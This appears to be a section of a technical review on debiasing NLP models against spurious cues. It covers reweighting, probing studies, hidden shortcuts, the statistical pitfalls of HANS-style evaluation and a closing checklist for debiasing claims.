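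The method suits logic because the answer doesn't depend on what the words mean. In relation extraction the answer does depend on meaning, so replacing "airport" with "K" may remove the evidence that one place serves another.

Instructions in training prompts can also keep a model from learning a misleading cue. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Llama 3 8B learned to rate restaurant reviews from data in which every review that mentioned ambience had a high rating. The training prompts included an instruction to rely on this pattern, but the test prompts did not. On test reviews that reversed the pattern, the best instruction recovered most of the accuracy that the model had lost because of it. To use this method, someone must first notice the pattern so they can describe it in the prompt.

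GRASP, from *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026), looks for an unwanted factor in the model's internal representations and blocks training updates that would make the model rely on it more. One test used a 32-billion-parameter coding model fine-tuned on insecure code, which can make such a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. GRASP removed all of the harmful answers and kept 98% of what the model had gained on the coding task. Word counts would probably have helped little there, because the problem came from what the code did and not from any particular word in it.

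## How debiasing methods are judged

Researchers usually check that a debiasing method raises accuracy on a de-biased test set and hardly lowers it on the original test set. In natural language inference, for example, *Mind the Trade-off* (2020) uses MNLI as the original test set, and the "hard" part of MNLI and HANS as the de-biased ones. The two sentences in a HANS pair share most of their words. For instance, "The doctor near the actor danced" contains all the words of "The actor danced", in the same order, but doesn't entail it. Fazla and Hashemi (2026) still report two scores, average accuracy and accuracy on the worst group, where a group is a combination of a label and a cue.

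Debiasing methods are judged on both the original test set and an altered one, because a gain on one can come with a loss on the other. *CausalAPM* (2023) concluded that the vast majority of debiasing methods improve on altered test sets at the expense of the original ones. Even a method that works can be expected to lose some performance on the original set, because the shortcut raises scores there. But a method can also score well on both sets for reasons that have little to do with debiasing.

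### When training and testing share a word list

The code for the 2020 relation-extraction experiment uses the same word list to adjust the training and to alter the test. A gain on such a test shows that the model can work without the listed words, but not what it uses instead. It might use the whole sentence or just another single word, such as "flights".

It can be hard to test a debiasing method on cues it was not aimed at. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose possible shortcuts in MNLI, each written as a rule that a program can check on any sentence pair. They then used the same rules to sort the training examples into groups for debiasing. They give little weight to accuracy on the worst negation group, because that grouping overlaps with the features they debias against, and prefer HANS, which other researchers wrote. The HANS sentences are independent,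 but three of the ten features are forms of word overlap, which is what HANS tests.

### Tuning and luck

Most debiasing methods have settings that the developer must choose, such as how much to reduce an example's weight. *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics* (2022) reports choosing its main setting by the score on HANS, following earlier work, because there was no separate altered set for tuning. Choosing settings this way can make a useless method appear to help. If HANS scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, and a developer tries ten useless settings once each, the best score will be about 6 points above the average. *Are Bias Mitigation Techniques for Deep Learning Effective?* (2021) found that methods are highly sensitive to the kind of data used for tuning, so a method tuned on its test set may do much worse when nobody knows the bias in advance.

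The standard deviation can be much larger than 4 points. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, fine-tuned ordinary BERT on MNLI with five random seeds. On the HANS word-overlap pairs where "entailment" is the wrong label, its accuracy averaged 38.9%, with a standard deviation of 18.8 points. One debiasing method averaged 53.2%, with a standard deviation of 14.2 points. The gain of 14 points has a margin of error of about 20 points.

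*Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019) reported large differences between runs and speculated that combining a main model with a biased one adds to the instability. *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training* (2021) also reported large differences between runs and listed four earlier papers that had found them. Because of this instability, *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) ran nearly all its HANS experiments five times.

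A debiasing method's measured gain depends on the baseline as well as the method. The best method in the tests by Ravuru and Srivastava raised BERT's HANS accuracy by 12.6 points, from 52.4% to 65.0%. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, ordinary BERT scored 62.4%, and the gain over that baseline would be under 3 points. The two baselines come from different training set-ups, so a gain is informative only if the ordinary model had the same set-up and as many runs as the debiased one.

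### Reweighting thousands of words at once

Altered test sets probably have undetected biases of their own. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (Serrano, Dodge and Smith, 2023) therefore introduces a test that uses ordinary held-out examples. It compares examples where a word appears with its usual label to examples where it appears with a different label.

Each label has a list of the 50 words with the highest z-scores in the training data, excluding very common words such as "the". One listed word is "nobody", which appears in 2,368 contradiction pairs in SNLI and in only 13 other pairs. A test example with a listed word goes into the usual-label group or the unusual-label group. It goes into both if it contains words listed for different labels.

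The next step is a permutation test. If the words had no influence on the model, its correct answers would fall randomly across the two groups. Shuffling the "right" and "wrong" marks among the examples simulates this. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the usual-label group does at least as well as it actually did. A formula gives this share exactly, so no actual shuffling is needed. Because the words are pooled, there is only one test and no need to correct for testing each word separately.

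Serrano and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large three times on each of three datasets: SNLI, QNLI (does this sentence answer the question?) and QQP (the Quora question pairs). They then looked for training weights *q* that would give every word the same weighted share of each label:

Σ q_i over examples with word *j* and label *y* / Σ q_i over examples with word *j* = 1 / number of labels

The equation was applied to all words that occur at least 100 times, which in SNLI is 3,866 words. An optimiser satisfies it as closely as possible by minimising the squared deviations. "Imbalance" below is the average gap between the two sides of the equation. For word pairs, it is the average gap from the overall label shares, over 200 randomly chosen pairs of neighbouring words.

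| | Imbalance, single words | Imbalance, word pairs | p-values, ordinary training | p-values, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 → 0.040 | 0.059 → 0.122 | 2×10⁻³⁵ to 2×10⁻²³ | 1×10⁻¹⁴ to 3×10⁻¹⁴ |
| QNLI | 0.042 → 0.012 | 0.134 → 0.173 | 0.006 to 0.05 | 0.26 to 0.76 |
| QQP | 0.154 → 0.047 | 0.215 → 0.224 | 2×10⁻²⁶ to 2×10⁻¹⁷ | 8×10⁻²⁰ to 1×10⁻⁵ |

On MNLI, which had little imbalance to begin with, reweighting raised the imbalance from 0.022 to 0.084, so the method was not pursued further on that dataset. Overall accuracy changed by only about a point. Very strong evidence of bias remained on SNLI and QQP after reweighting.

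A p-value depends on the number of examples as well as the size of the bias, so it can't show by itself how large the bias is. If a model gets 92% right in one group and 88% in the other, the gap is 4 points regardless of sample size, but the p-value is about 0.09 with 200 examples per group and about 10⁻¹¹ with 5,000.

For SNLI, the p-values can be roughly converted into a change in the accuracy gap between the two groups, because the test examples stayed the same and accuracy hardly changed. The p-values correspond to z-scores of about 10 to 12 before the reweighting and 7.6 after it, so the gap probably shrank by between a quarter and two fifths.

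To test whether the remaining bias came from pretraining, Serrano and colleagues trained LSTMs, an older type of network, from scratch on the same data. The LSTMs were also biased. Reweighting moved their SNLI p-value only from about 10⁻⁸² to 10⁻⁷⁵, and on QQP the evidence of bias became stronger. Pretraining therefore can't be the only source of the bias. On QNLI it seems to have reduced bias, since the LSTMs showed strong bias there and RoBERTa showed little.

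Serrano and colleagues suggest three explanations. One is that examples with unusual labels may be of lower quality. SNLI's premises are photo captions, which rarely reveal what someone's favorite thing is, so a pair that contains "favorite" and isn't labeled neutral may be odd. Another is that the unusual examples lack variety. To balance "nobody" exactly, its 13 unusual examples would each need about 364 times the weight of a usual one, and the model would still see only 13 different sentences.

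The last explanation is that a model could relearn the old bias through word pairs. Giving a few sentences enormous weight also ties their other words and phrases to their labels, which is probably why the imbalance of word pairs doubled in SNLI. This explanation is plausible, but the results from the three datasets don't fit it very well. Word pairs became clearly more imbalanced in QNLI, where evidence of bias in RoBERTa disappeared, but their imbalance hardly changed in QQP, where that evidence persisted.

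Under the low-quality explanation, labelling errors could account for some of the remaining gap, so this test is open to the same doubt as the split of Levy/Holt. Serrano and colleagues conclude that altering the distribution of existing training data may not be enough to reduce bias, and their results support this for reweighting. Adding new sentences to the training data would at least address its lack of variety.

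### Debiased answers from a model that still encodes the bias

Mendelson and Belinkov trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to predict biased features from the vector that a debiased BERT model computes to summarize a sentence pair. One probe predicted whether the hypothesis contained any of 27 negation words. Others predicted whether all the words of the hypothesis appeared in the premise, in any order or in the same order.

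They measured how easily a probe could do this by

compression = bits needed to send the answers without the model / bits needed with the probe's help

A compression of 1 means that the probe is no help. For word overlap on MNLI, compression was 1.9 for pretrained BERT, 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning and between 3.6 and 4.9 after debiasing. The debiased models got 53% to 75% right on the HANS pairs where ordinary BERT got 39%. Debiasing made the models' answers less biased, but it also made the biased feature easier to find inside them.

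The claim that more successful debiasing goes with a more visible bias has weaker support. Across methods, the correlation was positive in six of seven comparisons (0.29 to 0.76) and negative in the other. But each comparison covers only six to eight methods, and none of the correlations quite reaches statistical significance on its own. Mendelson and Belinkov provide better evidence by applying a single method at four strengths. The stronger the debiasing, the more easily the probe found word overlap.

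These results don't mean that debiasing failed. Mendelson and Belinkov say that the increase isn't necessarily bad. A model has to detect "not" to handle it correctly, and a good relation extraction model should be able to tell an airport from a museum. A probe shows what information is available in a model, not whether the model's answers depend on it. That information would matter if someone later trained a new classifier on the same representations, because the classifier could use the shortcut.

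### Trading one shortcut for another

Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, asked what a model learns when it can't use a particular shortcut. Nobody can list every shortcut in real data, so they built six small tasks, each with exactly two shortcuts. The debiasing methods targeted one and had no information about the other.

Three of the tasks use sentences and three use lists of numbers. In one sentence task, the model has to tell whether two words are synonyms or antonyms, given sentences such as "What the group hate most is the sickness" and "What the group hate most is the illness". The targeted shortcut is a single word, with "hate" replaced by "like" in some synonym pairs and by "love" in some antonym pairs. The hidden shortcut is an opening phrase about belief, which is the same in both sentences for synonyms and different for antonyms.

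These are BERT's results before and after reweighting. A strength of 0.5 means a shortcut doesn't affect the answers, and 1 means the answers always follow it. Accuracy is measured on test examples with neither shortcut, where guessing gets 50%.

| Task | Targeted shortcut | Hidden shortcut | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which first number is greater | 0.99 → 0.50 | 0.53 → 0.59 | 94.5 → 94.0 |
| Which sum is greater | 0.98 → 0.50 | 0.61 → 0.90 | 83.0 → 80.1 |
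| Divisibility of sums | 0.98 → 0.50 | 0.69 → 1.00 | 49.9 → 49.9 |
| Synonym or antonym | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.75 → 1.00 | 67.6 → 67.1 |
| "And" and "or" | 0.85 → 0.49 | 0.64 → 0.90 | 100 → 99.7 |
| Commonsense pronouns | 0.92 → 0.47 | 0.73 → 1.00 | 50.2 → 51.1 |

Reweighting removed the targeted shortcut every time, but the model then relied on the hidden one, and accuracy hardly changed. Reweighting would have looked very successful on a de-biased test set that altered only the targeted word, because the hidden shortcut would still have given the right answers.

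Combining the model with a biased one during training had much the same effect. By contrast, confidence regularisation, which makes a model less certain about biased examples, increased reliance on the hidden shortcut in three tasks and reduced it in the other three, though it also left more of the targeted shortcut in place. The main conclusions held for DeBERTa-large, a newer and bigger model.

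Ravichander and colleagues then removed the hidden shortcut, so a debiased model had only the task left to learn. On the greater-number task, reweighting raised accuracy from 87% to 96%. On divisibility and commonsense pronouns, accuracy stayed near 50% with every method, because BERT couldn't learn these tasks from the data. These results suggest that debiasing works when the model can learn the task and the shortcut is what prevents it from doing so.

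The choice of method also depends on the data. Deleting all the biased examples did worst when they made up most of the training set, because little was left to learn from. Reweighting examples and combining models worked better with more data. Wrong labels in the training data made both methods rely more on the hidden shortcut.

These tasks have two strong shortcuts, while real datasets have many weaker ones, so the switch may be less complete in practice. But there are signs of it in other studies. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) applied four techniques to ten language models to reduce racial, religious, gender or professional stereotypes. Reducing one kind often made others worse or made the models less coherent. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* found that some ways of dividing the data into groups gave worse results than no mitigation.

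### How strong and how common real biases are

Many benchmarks for debiasing are artificial, with a cue in every example that nearly always agrees with the label. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, checked whether real datasets look like this. They separate the *magnitude* of a bias from its *prevalence*:

magnitude of a cue = Σ P(y) log( P(y) / P(y | cue) ), summed over the labels *y*

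prevalence = share of examples with any cue whose magnitude is above a threshold

Magnitude is zero if the cue doesn't change the label shares. In the invented training set, the presence of "airport" has a magnitude of about 2.0 and its absence about 0.07. With the threshold at 0.1, only its presence counts. The bias is strong, but its prevalence is 5% because only that share of the sentences contains the word.

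Kuang and colleagues found that real biases were generally weaker and much less common than those in benchmarks. At the same threshold, prevalence was 1 in the benchmarks, compared with 0.08 for the link between men and skateboards in COCO, a collection of photographs, and 0.15 for the link between race and predicted risk in COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending.

This matters for methods that work without a list of cues. They usually train a deliberately biased helper model, then give less weight to the examples that the helper finds easy. Here are average accuracies on balanced test images of digits, where the bias in training is a link between digit and colour:

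| Bias in the training data | Ordinary training | LfF method | DisEnt method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and common | 53.4 | 64.6 | 67.4 |
| Strong but rare | 89.8 | 63.3 | 72.2 |
| Weak and rare | 91.7 | 69.7 | 74.9 |
| None | 94.1 | 70.2 | 75.2 |

Both methods help only in the top row, and they lower scores by about 20 points on unbiased data. When most examples have no cue, the helper model learns the real task from them and predicts them easily. The method then puts too little emphasis on these examples, which would be the most useful for training the main model.

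Results on text are mixed. Compared with ordinary training, JTT, a method of this type, lowered worst-group accuracy on MNLI from 76.4% to 73.0% but raised it on a set of online comments from 50.9% to 59.5%. Kuang and colleagues shuffled the words in the helper model's training sentences so that it could learn cues but not the task. This raised JTT's worst-group accuracy on MNLI to 75.7%, still slightly below ordinary training.

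The prevalence figures for COCO and COMPAS each cover one attribute, but text has thousands of words, and many slight biases can together make bias common. Du and colleagues' counts of biased words differed widely between datasets, so anyone who wants to use a debiasing method should first measure the bias in their dataset.

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one benchmark do poorly on another. They advise choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the problem at hand. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found the same pattern. Retraining only BERT's last layer on balanced groups was the best method for recognising toxic comments, with 71.8% in the worst group, but it was no better than ordinary training for natural language inference. The method that did best on HANS reached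 only 64.7% on toxic comments.

A debiasing method may also have nothing to remove, because a model does not always use a cue that correlates with a label in the dataset. Ravuru and Srivastava had GPT-4o edit examples to remove a suspected cue while keeping the label correct, then measured how much the model's prediction changed. In a check of 100 edits, 94 kept the label. Of ten cues that clearly correlated with a label in MNLI, BERT used nine and RoBERTa used six. Neither used the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although it multiplied the odds of the associated label by ten.

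### How far to trust altered test sets

The main reason to use altered test sets is that ordinary ones contain too few examples with missing or misleading cues to measure how a model handles them. Altered sets have flaws, but when researchers compare two models on the same set, many of those flaws affect both.

*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) warns against reading too much into such tests. Researchers often cite the failures of old models as facts about current ones. In 2017, the best system in a well-known study of reading comprehension scored 81 on the original test and 39 and 50 on two altered ones. By 2019, a newer model scored 69 and 77 on the altered tests, but later papers kept citing the 2017 result as a weakness of language models in general. In a sample of ten papers from 2021 that analysed pretrained models, five studied only BERT, and none studied a model released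 after the summer of 2019.

HANS has also become dated. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) reports that DeBERTa-v3-base scored 98.5% on the word-overlap part of HANS, compared with 89.7% on ordinary MNLI examples. A method that improves BERT on HANS may thus be solving a problem that later models don't have. Ravuru and Srivastava still tested BERT and RoBERTa in August 2026 because earlier work had established which shortcuts these two models use, but the results are weak evidence about the models people now rely on.

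Bowman also objects to test sets made of examples that some model got wrong. That model scores zero on such a set however good it is, and similar models score badly too. The score itself therefore doesn't measure ability, although comparing models on the set may still be useful. This objection applies to attacks that search for damaging synonyms, but not to swaps from a fixed list. It partly applies to the "hard" part of MNLI, since Bowman notes that filtering examples with weak models can also distort scores.

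Li and colleagues point out in their survey that some methods of building an altered set also change how common each label is. They report that training on filtered data can make a model worse on text from other sources and easier to attack, because the discarded examples contained useful information.

### A checklist for claims of debiasing

A claim that a method has debiased a model should meet these conditions:

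1. The ordinary model used the cue. Removing the cue from a sentence, with the label unchanged, should have moved its predictions.
2. The cue is misleading or often missing in the text the model is meant for, and there is an estimate of how often.
3. The results include the original test set, a test for lost cues, a test for misleading cues, and unaltered text from another source.
4. Some of the cues in the test were not on the list used in training, and someone chose them by a different rule.
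5. Nobody used the test sets to choose settings or to decide when to stop training.
6. The ordinary model and the debiased one each had at least five runs in the same set-up, and the report gives the spread as well as the average.
7. The gain appears as a difference in accuracy with a margin of error, not only as a p-value.
8. The method beats a simple control, such as masking random words.
9. Reliance on other cues, including word pairs and word overlap, didn't increase.
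10. The method does little harm when the training data has no bias.
11. At least one of the models is recent enough for the result to matter to people who use such models now.
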